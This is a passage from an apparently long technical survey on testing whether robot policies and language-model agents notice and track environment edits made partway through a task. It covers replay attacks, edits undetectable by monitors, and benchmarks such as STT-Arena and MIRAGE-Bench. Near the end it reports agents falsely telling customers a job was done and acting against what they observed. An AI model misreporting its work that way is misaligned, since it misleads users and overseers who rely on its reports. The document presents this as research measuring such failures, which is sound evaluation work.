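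### Replayed readings and test signals

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an active monitor does no better against an omniscient adversary, even though the adversary doesn't know the monitor's test signal. In a linear system, the response to the test signal and the effect of the edit add up. The test signal therefore produces the same response whether or not there was an edit, and an edit that has no effect on the readings without the test signal also has none with it.

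A test signal can nevertheless expose a replay, in which the adversary plays back old readings. These contain the response to an old signal instead of the current one. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives a simple version for a system whose whole state is measured. The monitor computes the residual

rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − A zₜ − B(ūₜ + eₜ)

where z is the received reading, ū the planned control signal and e the secret random signal. If the readings are live, e has really moved the system, and subtracting its effect leaves a residual unrelated to e. If they are old, the subtraction removes something that was never there, so the residual is negatively correlated with e.

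Suppose the secret signal nudges a robot arm at random, and random disturbances of the same average size also move it. Suppose too that the planned movements match those in the recording. Under replay, the residual contains an old nudge, a disturbance and the current nudge with its sign reversed. Its correlation with the current nudge is −1/√3, or about −0.58. After about 12 steps, this is twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation. If the nudges are a tenth of the size of the disturbances, the correlation is only about −0.10, and it takes about 400 steps for chance fluctuations to shrink to half that size. Larger nudges reveal a replay sooner but disturb the arm more.

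Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. They started two runs from matched states and, partway through, gave the robot in one run the camera stream from the other. Their monitor used a learned model to predict embeddings of the next camera images from the commands, including the secret signal. It detected none of 30 replays without the signal and 29 of 30 with it, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, it raised an alarm before the replay began. With the signal, the monitor also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 clean episodes, compared with none without it.

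Their replay closely resembles showing the sham branch's pictures to an agent in the edited branch. An agent that acts partly at random unintentionally produces a test signal, and its random choices can expose the replay if they differ between the two branches. A shadow copy avoids this problem because its pictures include the response to the agent's actual commands.

### Invisible edits give the agent nothing to track

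If an edit changes no observations, neither the agent nor the monitor can detect it. For example, if the only sensor on a rail measures velocity, a jump in position cannot test whether the agent tracks position. An experimenter who removes every detectable sign of an edit also removes everything the test was supposed to measure.

An agent can know about an edit that changes no readings only if it learned about the edit beforehand. For example, if it learned at the start that the diamond would disappear at step 100, it can believe at step 101 that the diamond is gone. Without that information, even full knowledge of the starting state does not help, because the readings never change.

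However, the theorem requires only that the readings match *some* undisturbed run. If they match the run that would have happened without the edit, the agent can't learn from them that the variable changed. But they may instead match a different ordinary run, in which the variable really took its new value. For example, if removing the diamond produces exactly the readings of a real theft, no monitor can tell that an experimenter removed it, but a good agent can still work out that it is gone. Realistic edits should produce this second kind of match.

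This is also possible with a frozen camera, if some ordinary episodes combine a theft with the same camera fault. The episode is then a conflict case that looks natural, and the agent has a fair chance of resolving it because the scale still works.

### Where the linear theory stops

Any monitor that uses only the records gives the same result for two identical records, whatever physics produced them, so the basic argument does not require linearity. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that if an undetectable change exists in a noise-free system, one also exists in the same system with noise. Noise can also hide changes that would be detectable without it.

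The algebra fails in some cases, most importantly when objects touch. Suppose the camera is frozen and the arm's joint sensors are live. While the arm stays away from the pedestal, the joint readings are the same whether or not the diamond is there. In a linear system, no command to the arm could make them differ, but in the vault the agent can close the gripper and find nothing in it. The calculation for a jump also doesn't cover changes to physical parameters. Doubling the diamond's mass, for example, changes how it responds to forces. If the diamond rests on a shelf without a scale, no reading changes until something pushes or lifts it, so the effect on the readings can depend on what the agent does.

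Cancellation based on a linear model may be imperfect even where the model is a fair approximation. In simulations reported in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026), cancelling signals computed this way left a small difference in the received readings. A shadow copy avoids this source of error because it runs the full simulator.

Test signals are also harder to analyse in nonlinear systems. For a linear system, engineers can calculate how much a replay changes the spread of the prediction errors. In *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) note that this calculation is far more complex for nonlinear systems. They instead derive a lower bound on how much the outputs must differ when two inputs differ by a given amount.

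The experimenter can run the edited and unedited worlds side by side, give both the same actions, and subtract the readings instead of computing C Aᵏ d. The result holds only for the actions tried, so they should include ones that touch the edited object, since those are the most likely to reveal the edit.

### Reaching the new state through events in the simulator

The most natural way to remove the diamond is to have the robber take it. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a bus brakes suddenly and a passenger, Tom, falls and injures Jerry. To ask what would have happened if Tom had not fallen, one could keep the sudden braking and make Tom stand still. But people rarely manage that, so a model trained on real cases has little basis for predicting what follows. It is more natural to suppose that the bus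 slowed down gradually. The paper uses optimisation to find the smallest change to a variable and its earlier causes that gives the variable its new value and keeps the whole combination above a threshold of naturalness.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) distinguishes intervention, which keeps the background conditions and breaks a causal law, from backtracking, which keeps the laws and changes the background conditions as little as possible. In a simulator, the experimenter can backtrack by restoring a save from before the theft and changing the robber's starting position or random numbers. If one rerun in a hundred ends in a theft, getting one takes about a hundred reruns on average. Scripting the robber takes fewer reruns, but he may then move in a way he never did in training.

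Smaller changes can be made by applying a force. Giving a 0.1 kg diamond an extra 0.5 m/s within one 0.1-second step takes 0.5 newtons, about half the diamond's weight. Spreading the change over ten steps reduces the force to 0.05 newtons. Momentum then changes for a physical reason, although a force with no visible source may still look odd. Forces cannot change a colour or the strength of gravity. *CausalWorld* has a related limit, since its tasks carry over to the real robot only if they are restricted to variables the robot can physically act on.

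The main drawback of a natural cause is that it brings back the clues that a direct edit avoids, such as the opening door. Freezing the camera before the robber arrives hides the visual clues, but not the door sensor readings. The experimenter therefore needs comparison episodes in which the robber opens the door, walks to the pedestal and leaves without the diamond.

### Borrowing states from natural episodes

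The experimenter can copy the new value from an episode in which the change happened without an edit, rather than invent one. For example, after real thefts the diamond may usually be in the robber's bag and almost never on a shelf outside the vault, so a copied position is more plausible than one chosen for convenience.

A value that is plausible on its own may not fit the rest of the state. For example, if an edit puts the diamond in the robber's bag while the robber is at home, the bag should be at home too. Copying the whole state from another episode avoids such contradictions, but it also moves the guard and the arm, so the agent's memory no longer matches the events that led to the new state. The experimenter can look for an episode that already resembles the current one, but this requires many more episodes. If 10,000 episodes contain 100 thefts, and the guard can be in ten places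 and the arm in ten positions, there is only about one theft for each combination. Copying also can't produce values that never occurred naturally.

### Changing a value gradually

Spreading a change over many steps makes it harder to distinguish from ordinary disturbances. In the Kalman filter example, the variances imply that the diamond's position typically drifts at random by about 1.5 cm per step, which adds up to about 30 cm over 400 steps. An edit that moves the diamond an extra 30 cm over those 400 steps is therefore one standard deviation of its usual movement. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, even the best possible test, given the start and shape of the edit in advance, would detect it only about 9% of the time. If the same edit took 20 steps, that test would detect it about 98% of the time. Slower edits bring the detection rate closer to 1%, but it stays above 1% for any finite number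 of steps.

The camera shows the diamond's position throughout, so the agent can track the diamond even when no monitor can reliably detect that someone is moving it. CausalWorld's intervention actors can make this kind of edit because they can act at every step.

Gradual edits take time, and the agent may undo them if its job includes keeping the diamond in place. They also have no clear moment of change from which to measure how long the agent takes to respond. They only suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as position, mass and friction, so they can't be used to remove the diamond, which is either present or absent.

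### Testing edits with a classifier

Whichever method the experimenter uses, a classifier can test whether edited episodes are distinguishable from natural ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the procedure. The experimenter pools equal numbers of labeled edited and natural episodes, shuffles them, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The experimenter then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and measures its accuracy on the test set. If the two kinds have the same distribution, accuracy should be near 50%, and with 400 independent test episodes it would exceed about 54% only one time in twenty. Branches from the same save are not independent, so they should all go into the same set.

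The experimenter wants the classifier to distinguish edited branches from sham branches, because if it cannot, the edit may have left the agent nothing to track. Ideally, the classifier cannot distinguish edited branches from natural thefts, which would mean the edit looks realistic. For a frozen-camera test, the natural thefts should include the same camera fault. In both comparisons, the classifier should receive only what the agent receives, because the true state would reveal the edit.

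A classifier may also succeed because the edited episodes began differently, for instance with the robber nearby. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, separate such differences from differences in the dynamics by training two classifiers. They use them to train an agent in one environment for another with different dynamics, but the same calculation works for edits:

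Δ = log [p(edited | s, a, s′) / p(natural | s, a, s′)] − log [p(edited | s, a) / p(natural | s, a)]

The first classifier receives the situation s, the action a and the next situation s′, and the second receives only s and a. If both give "edited" a probability of 0.9, Δ is zero, and all the evidence of an edit comes from s and a. If the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.5, Δ is log 9, or about 2.2, so the transition itself looks edited. When the agent's observations do not show the whole state, s should be a sequence of recent observations and actions.

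This check needs hundreds of episodes of each kind, and natural thefts with a camera fault may be scarce. A weak classifier also passes bad edits, so it needs the same kind of positive control as a surprise score. A very strong classifier can instead detect a rendering difference that the agent would never notice. The experimenter should still remove the difference if possible, because nobody can be sure in advance what the agent will notice.

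## Measuring whether a control policy's behaviour follows the edit

An agent's reaction to an edit is easiest to measure in a control policy, which sends commands to motors or game controls many times a second, so any reaction soon shows in its actions. Interpreting the reaction is harder. A robot arm that keeps carrying the diamond after the diamond's weight doubles may have worked out the new weight, or it may just push harder whenever the diamond sags.

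### What to measure, and against what

The earliest sign that behaviour follows the edit is a change of action. Many policies assign a probability to each possible action, so the experimenter can measure the total variation distance between the action probabilities in the edited and sham branches. This distance should be zero if no evidence of the edit has reached the agent. Once the actions differ, the comparison quickly loses its meaning, because the agent is soon in a different place in each branch and would act differently whatever it believed.

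For later steps, the usual measures are recovery time, which is how long performance takes to return to a chosen level, and failure rate, such as the share of trips on which the arm drops the diamond. The level the agent finally reaches is separate from both, since a robot can stumble for a long time and still end up with a good gait. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) distinguishes final performance from performance during recovery in 108 matched tasks with a damaged six-legged robot.

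Besides the sham and untouched branches, the experimenter needs an agent that had the new value from the start. Suppose an arm carries a diamond between two pedestals in 10 seconds, and after the diamond's weight doubles, the trips take 16, 13, 12 and 12 seconds. If an agent that always had the heavy diamond also takes 12 seconds, the edited agent has recovered by the third trip, and the remaining 2-second difference is due to the heavier load. Comparing it only with the sham branch would wrongly suggest that it never recovered.

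Some policies take the physical parameters as an input, which allows a more exact comparison. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, score a walking robot by

S = 100% × (R − R_blind) / (R_oracle − R_blind)

where R is the agent's average total reward, R_blind is the reward of the same policy given the old parameters, and R_oracle is its reward given the true new ones. If the blind policy takes 15 seconds a trip, the oracle 12 and the agent 12.6, and reward falls in proportion to time, the agent has closed 80% of the gap. When the blind policy does almost as well as the oracle, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unreliable. The edit is then a poor test anyway, because the agent hardly needs to know about it.

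### Perturbing the Rubik's Cube hand

The most thorough early experiment of this kind is in OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to manipulate the cube with a five-fingered hand, then ran it on a real hand. Ordinary software computed the solution, so the policy only had to carry out the moves, which were rotations that turn the top face by 90 degrees and flips that bring a different face to the top. The policy was a recurrent network trained on an ever wider range of cube sizes, masses, gravity and other properties. Akkaya and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned to identify the physics of its particular cube and hand as it went along.

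The experimenters ran 10,000 simulated trials with a target of 50 flips each. Without interference, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the trial, to about 4 seconds, and failures were most common early on. In other trials, they interfered after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

One perturbation erased the policy's memory without changing the environment. The next flip of the cube took longer, and then flip times fell again. The delay was smaller than at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues attribute both results to the cube's position, since it is placed at random at the start of a trial but already sits well in the hand after ten flips.

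Another kind of edit resampled all the randomised physical properties while leaving the cube, the hand and the memory as they were. Flip times again rose and then fell, but the policy failed more often than after a memory wipe. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it kept acting in ways that suited the old physics. Because all the properties changed at once, the result does not show which ones mattered.

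In the third kind, a random joint stopped moving. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did quite as well as a comparison group that had a broken joint from the beginning. That group never did as well as the policy with an undamaged hand. Tests with face rotations gave similar results.

Akkaya and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure to catch up. The policy may have "locked in" some information in its memory and become less adjustable, or the comparison group may be ahead because it has had at least ten more flips to learn about the damage. Comparing the groups at the same number of flips after the break would help to distinguish these explanations. If the policy is still worse than the comparison group at the fifth flip with a broken joint, the extra practice can't be the reason. The flips after the 30th are harder to interpret because the description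 of the experiment doesn't specify whether the first broken joint works again when the next one breaks. If it stays broken, some hands then have two broken joints while those in the comparison group have one.

Locking in can be a reasonable result of how an agent was trained. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) notes that training usually draws the physical parameters once per episode and then keeps them constant. If the diamond's weight never changed during a training episode and all readings were equally noisy, the agent was right to estimate it by averaging the readings from every lift. But if the agent still does this when the weight doubles after 20 lifts, it needs another 20 lifts to move its estimate halfway to the new value.

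### Trials that drop out

A policy can seem to adapt because the hard trials end sooner. Suppose half the trials use an easy cube that takes 4 seconds to flip. The other half use a hard cube that takes 8 seconds, and the hand drops it on 10% of flips, which ends the trial. The average flip time starts at 6 seconds. By the eleventh flip, only about 35% of the hard trials are left, so the average has fallen to about 5 seconds, even though the policy flips neither cube any faster.

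Akkaya and colleagues warn of this and therefore calculate flip times only from trials that reached all 50 flips, so the set of trials stays the same from the first flip to the last. Two conditions still aren't comparable, because each loses different trials. If resampling the physics causes the trials with the hardest cubes to fail before 50 flips, the remaining trials make the change look less disruptive than it was.

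The problem can still affect the failure rates. After a joint breaks, the hands that have lost an important joint fail first and those that have lost a minor one carry on, so some of the later decline in failures may reflect this rather than learning. This also favours the group with a broken joint from the start, because many of its worst cases have already failed by the time a joint breaks in the other group. That could account for part of the gap between the groups.

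Starting the edited and sham branches from the same save makes it easier to compare completion times when some attempts fail. The experimenter can compare times only for pairs in which both branches finish, and report separately how often the edited branch fails when the sham branch does not. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep every pair by counting a failed attempt as taking the maximum time allowed.

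### What the hand's memory contained

Akkaya and colleagues also tried to read physical properties from the policy's memory. They trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict whether a property was above or below its average, using the memory contents at 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 or 9.6 seconds into an episode. The predictions were close to chance at the start of an episode. Accuracy then rose quickly to over 80% for cube size, but stayed between 50% and 60% for the mass of the Rubik's Cube. A policy trained to turn a plain block stored more information about mass. They suggest that this is because it tosses the block around, while the Rubik's Cube policy moves more deliberately and needs that information less.

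A finer version divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins, so guessing corresponds to an uncertainty of 3 bits. The predictor's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, the same as narrowing eight equally likely bins to four. This timing fits the behaviour, since the first flip takes five to six seconds and later ones are faster. In the block task, the accuracy of the size readout also rose with training variety, from 68% for the least varied training to 83% for the most varied.

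The readouts that Akkaya and colleagues report all come from episodes in which the property kept one value, with no resampling or other change partway through. Their evidence therefore shows separately that the memory comes to contain information about a constant property, and that behaviour suffers and then recovers when properties change. Nobody checked whether the readout moved from the old cube size to the new one as the flip times recovered.

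### Editing Atari games to test explanations

An edit can also test an explanation of an agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined explanations based on the areas that saliency maps highlight. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

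They then tested three hypotheses of their own by editing the game state in Toybox. They used three kinds of saliency map, and none of the hypotheses held up.

| Hypothesis | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the agent has learned to aim at a tunnel through the wall | Shift the bricks sideways, or mirror the scene | The highlighting did not move with the tunnel and depended on its location |
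| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, fix or count down the score | Rewards fell by differing amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same |
| In Amidar, the agent picks out nearby enemies in order to avoid them | Move enemies closer or further away | Highlighting showed no relation to distance |

The score edits are the most informative because Atrey and colleagues also measured how they affected the agent's play. One edit set the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps, and another started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step. The agent often died earlier than usual, so the displayed score did affect its behaviour. But changes in the maps' highlighting were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps gave little indication of which edits would reduce reward.

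For the other two hypotheses, Atrey and colleagues measured only the highlighting, not how often the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel or ran away from the moved enemy. Their results undermine saliency maps as evidence for these skills, but the agents could still have had them. The direct test would be to shift the tunnel and record where the ball goes.

These agents had no recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated edits would not work well on recurrent agents, which can remember earlier edits. In the Rubik's Cube trials, the first change had already affected the policy's memory by the time the second was made. Starting a fresh branch for each edit avoids this problem.

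### Later robots

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that policies can recover from a change partway through an episode, including on real robots. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one policy on a large variety of simulated robots and gave it a memory that extends across attempts. They locked one knee of a four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped forwards at first but was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds, although the policy had not trained on any three-legged robots. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it began to walk, and when they unlocked them, it went back to rolling. The return to rolling is informative because walking still worked and no stumble forced the robot to change. However, the robot may have reacted directly to its wheels turning again when commanded.

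As in 2019, the evidence does not show whether what these policies store changes when the robot or its load changes mid-run. Liu and colleagues found that the internal activations for four humanoid robots start out similar and form separate clusters by five seconds, but they tracked this only in undisturbed runs. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a policy with 2,084 parameters to fly many kinds of quadrotor. A linear probe on its memory explained about 95% of the variance in the ratio of thrust to weight across simulated craft. They also rested a tool on a quadrotor in flight, and it soon held its height again, but they do not report the probe's output while the tool was there, so we cannot tell whether the stored ratio fell. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) tracks a readout over repeated attempts to handle a box with an off-centre weight, but the weight stays in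 one place during each series of attempts.

Li and colleagues tracked an estimate across a change. Their four-legged robot has a separate network that estimates joint limits and body weight from the last 20 time steps. When they abruptly restricted the joints or added a load, the estimates reached the new values within 0.4 seconds. At 50 steps a second, that is also how long the network's input still contains readings from before the change. The result shows that an estimate can keep up with an edit. It doesn't show that an ordinary policy would form such an estimate without being trained to, because they trained this network on the true values and built the controller to use its output. In their simulations, a policy that mapped the history directly to actions generally did worse.

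Their success rates are for changes present from the start, with ten trials per condition. With a 5 kg load, the adaptive robot succeeded in half the trials and the non-adaptive one in none. For changes during a walk, they show representative trials. None of this newer work repeats OpenAI's comparison between a joint that breaks partway through and one that was always broken, so the suspected locking in remains unconfirmed. A milder version has some support from Push-T, where *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026) finds that estimating the physics from a fixed stretch of past observations slows recovery after an abrupt change, because the stretch mixes old evidence with new. Run and Ding (2026) treat such stale evidence as the central difficulty in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt through their recent history without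 changing their weights. They recommend measuring recovery after each change, since an agent's average reward can hide it.

### Recovery without an updated estimate

A policy can react to an edit and recover from it without estimating the edited variable. Suppose a controller holds the diamond up with 100 newtons of force for every metre the diamond is below its target height. A 0.1 kg diamond sinks about 1 cm before the force balances its weight. If the experimenter doubles the mass, the diamond sinks to about 2 cm and the force doubles. The action changes and the arm doesn't drop the diamond, even though the controller has no memory. Adding a term that accumulates the error over time would bring the diamond back to its target height. The quadrotor that regained its height under the tool could have done this the same way.

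In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) give a practical reason to measure whether a policy's behaviour follows the edit. They compared ways of preparing policies in simulation for real robots, and found that applying random forces during training worked as well as using recurrent policies that adapt as they run.

Feedback is not always enough for a policy to adapt to changed physics. *Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* reports that in Push-T experiments, LeWorldModel, with its learned dynamics frozen, fell from 97% success to zero under changes such as an 80% heavier block and an actuator that was weaker and pushed at the wrong angle. A system that kept re-estimating the physics adapted to such changes, but it scored zero on a nearly frictionless surface, which its equations did not allow for.

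What the test can show therefore depends heavily on the choice of edit. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "overlapping" changes, where one policy can do well without knowing which condition it is in, from "non-overlapping" ones, where every policy without memory or knowledge of the condition does badly in at least one condition. Changes to mass and gravity are usually overlapping. Reversing the motors, so that a command to go left moves the arm right, is non-overlapping. The paper's benchmark keeps the condition constant within an episode, but an experimenter could reverse the motors partway through. To recover, the agent would then have to pick up some information about the change, though perhaps only a single bit.

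Wiping the policy's memory is another check. In the Rubik's Cube study, this slowed the policy even though the world stayed the same, so the policy was not purely reactive. But the useful part of the memory may not have been about physics. For example, the inputs for OpenAI's block task include noisy positions but no velocities, so a policy like this also needs memory to judge how fast things are moving. The higher failure rate after resampling suggests that the memory did hold something specific to the old physics, but the new physics may have caused the extra failures by itself. Separating these effects would take all four combinations of kept or wiped memory with old or new physics, and Akkaya and colleagues report three of them.

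| | Physics unchanged | Physics resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | Flips get faster, then steady | Slower flips and more failures, then recovery |
| Memory wiped | Slower flips but few failures, then recovery | Not reported |

If wiping the memory at the moment of resampling made failures rarer, the old memory must have been doing harm.

Removing the edit can also reveal stored information. Brito and McNamee (2025), in *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation*, disturbed the actuators of a simulated point mass, let a controller adapt, and then removed the disturbance. The point mass temporarily veered off in the opposite direction. They interpret this after-effect as a sign of an internal model rather than reactive control. It shows that something learned during the disturbance persisted, but an accumulated error also produces an after-effect. Their own controller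 learns a correction to its actions without explicitly estimating what is wrong with the actuators.

A more direct test gives the agent the same current observation after two different histories. In the edited branch of the vault example, the experimenter secretly doubles the diamond's weight, then the arm lifts it once, puts it down and returns to its starting position. In the sham branch, the arm does the same with the ordinary diamond. Just before the second lift, the experimenter sets the arm to an identical pose in both branches, so that every sensor reads the same, and leaves the agent's memory unchanged. If the arm grips harder in the edited branch from the first command, before the diamond can sag, the difference must come from the agent's memory rather than from feedback during the current lift. However, the memory might contain an instruction to grip harder rather than the information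 that the diamond is heavy. A task in which extra weight calls for a different response, such as choosing which of two shelves can bear the diamond, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

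## Testing language-model agents whose environment changes during a task

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to query a database or read a file, and it often writes out its reasoning between calls. Unlike with a robot arm, an experimenter can ask the agent what it believes, but its answers need careful interpretation. An agent that is wrong about its environment may never have checked it, may have checked it and carried on regardless, or may have seen the change and drawn the wrong conclusion.

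### Databases and files in place of physics

In these tests, the state is the contents of a database, a set of files, a map or a text-based household, plus any timers and rules that will change them. The observation is whatever a tool returns. The experimenter edits the state by writing to the database between two tool calls. A full save consists of the database, the files, the clock and the transcript, which is the record of instructions, tool calls and results that the model works from.

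In a text version of the vault, a table records where each object is. The agent calls one tool for a description of the camera picture and another for the scale reading. If the experimenter changes the diamond's location in the table and both tools read from it, their outputs reflect the change. If the camera tool reads from an unedited copy, it is a frozen sensor. The experimenter can also change what a tool returns without editing the table.

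*AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, lists two such manipulations among its planned additions: a tool that returns an outdated snapshot, and a tool that reports success without changing anything. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error. An agent that simply retries may perform the action twice. Checking the state before retrying made agents more reliable.

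A camera delivers a picture at every step, but a tool returns nothing until the agent calls it, so whether evidence arrives depends heavily on the agent's own choices. However, the transcript records exactly what the agent received.

Sham edits need to be repeated more with language-model agents than in a deterministic simulator, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks twice without any fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With only one sham branch, many harmless edits would look disruptive.

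### STT-Arena and its mid-task triggers

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 227 tasks in which the environment changes while the agent is working. Each task has a trigger, made up of a condition and an effect. The condition depends on the current state and on time or place, and the effect changes the state or makes a tool unavailable. The program checks the condition at every step and applies the effect as soon as the condition is met.

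In one example, the agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle leaves, an emergency order shortens the clinic's hours from 8:00–17:00 to 8:00–12:00 and moves the delivery deadline from 17:00 to 10:00. The normal plan calls the tool that lists opening hours only before dispatch, so to learn of the change the agent has to call it again or ask the simulated user, who knows the new hours. It must then cancel the delivery and send a faster vehicle.

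Hui and colleagues screened each task by having one agent write a plan for the unchanged environment and another carry it out in the changing one. They kept the task only if the trigger fired on schedule, made the intended change and broke the plan. Code scores each tested agent by the final state of the database. In 30 of the tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the user.

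They tested 20 existing models, three times each. The table lists three of the stronger models and the weakest, with the percentage of tasks each solved.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

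Claude 4.6 Opus had the best overall score. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

An agent may score low because it missed the change or because the task is hard even without one. To tell these apart, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and retested four models. All four did better, and their ranking changed substantially, so the original scores partly measure something that a static test doesn't.

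The researchers compared successful and failed runs to find out what went wrong. In a dominant type of failure, the agent acted on an outdated view of the world state. It kept to its old plan and repeated nearly the same tool calls, for instance retrying a blocked route, without checking what had changed. Other agents saw an error but misread its cause, for example by mistaking a policy restriction for a wrongly entered parameter. Others changed their plan but never checked that the new one had met the goal.

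Hui and colleagues also trained a small model on example runs from which they had edited out these failures. The editing mainly made the model more efficient. It needed less than half as many tool calls as a version trained on the unedited runs, and it solved 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 23.1%.

### Belief inertia and the True Belief Value

The final state of a database can't show whether an agent's beliefs were correct. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) measured belief directly in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator. They studied cases where an agent receives an observation and then reasons as if it hadn't. For example, a tool result lists a knife on the countertop, but the agent then thinks it still needs to find one.

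They add a yes-or-no question to the transcript, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever came before, so they subtract the result of asking the same question with an empty history:

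β(h, q) = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here h is the history, q the question, ℓ a logit and ∅ the empty history. The True Belief Value is

A = y β(h, q)

where y is +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. A positive A means that the belief agrees with the true state, and its size serves as a rough measure of confidence.

Suppose the question is whether the diamond is on the pedestal. With the history, "yes" scores 5 and "no" scores 2, a difference of 3. Without the history, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, a difference of 1. So β is 3 − 1 = 2, and A is 2 if the diamond is there and −2 if it is gone.

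Wang and colleagues call this probing, but unlike the probes described so far, it requires no extra trained model and uses the agent's output rather than its internal activations. In 100 sampled cases, they compared the result with the agent's next written thought. The two agreed 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". The measure therefore predicts what the agent will write next, though both the measure and the written thought could misrepresent what drives the agent's actions.

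Subtracting the empty-history score can also mislead. If the difference between "yes" and "no" is −3 without the history and −1 with it, β is +2. The history has made "yes" more likely relative to "no", but "no" is still about 2.7 times as likely as "yes". An experimenter should also report the unsubtracted difference.

They collected 100 cases of neglect, from agents trained on demonstrations and agents trained by reinforcement learning, and measured A at three moments. A was near zero before the agent acted. It was strongly negative after the action but before the result arrived, because the agent had formed a wrong expectation of what the action would do. It rose slightly after the result but stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this failure to update belief inertia.

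The researchers selected these cases because the agent had ignored the observation, so the negative values don't show how common the problem is. However, they report that such neglect was the predominant failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs. A long, crowded transcript was not the main reason, since 95% of the cases still showed inertia when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the crucial observation.

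The researchers then wrote a description of the true state into the history. The True Belief Value turned positive for both types of agent, and the agents completed many more tasks. This suggests that the agents could have acted correctly if they had updated their beliefs. But the added text may have helped by giving new information or by repeating old information more prominently. It would help separate these explanations to repeat only the ignored observation in one branch and add an irrelevant true statement of the same length in another.

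In their remedy, the agent writes down what it expects, compares this with what it observes, and then restates its belief. The comparison is a verbal version of a surprise score. The method raised one trained agent's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 70.8% to 79.1%.

Nobody edited the household in this study. An edit can reverse the sign of the True Belief Value without any change in the agent. Removing the diamond, for example, changes y from +1 to −1, so an A of +2 immediately becomes −2. A negative value is a sign of inertia only if it persists after the agent has received adequate evidence of the removal.

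### How often agents miss what happened

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on agents that wrongly assume success. The researchers froze transcripts at moments when an action had not had the expected effect, then asked models for the next step. In one transcript, the agent has tried to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark, but the page still shows Mike's. An agent that assumes the switch worked sends Mark's password to Mike. Across such transcripts, models acted unfaithfully to what they had observed 21% to 56% of the time. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human judgements only about three quarters of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

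In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied cases where agents told customers a job was done when the database showed otherwise. Such cases made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state independently. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the independent check may not fully explain the gap. Language models asked to spot the false claims did poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 on these tasks. An experimenter who has the true state should compare the claims with it directly.

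Agents notice explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong data. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models, putting one fault into each trial except the controls. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the usual format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so a good part of the 58.8% may be general suspicion. Telling agents to check every result made no clear difference in the one pair of models he tried it on.

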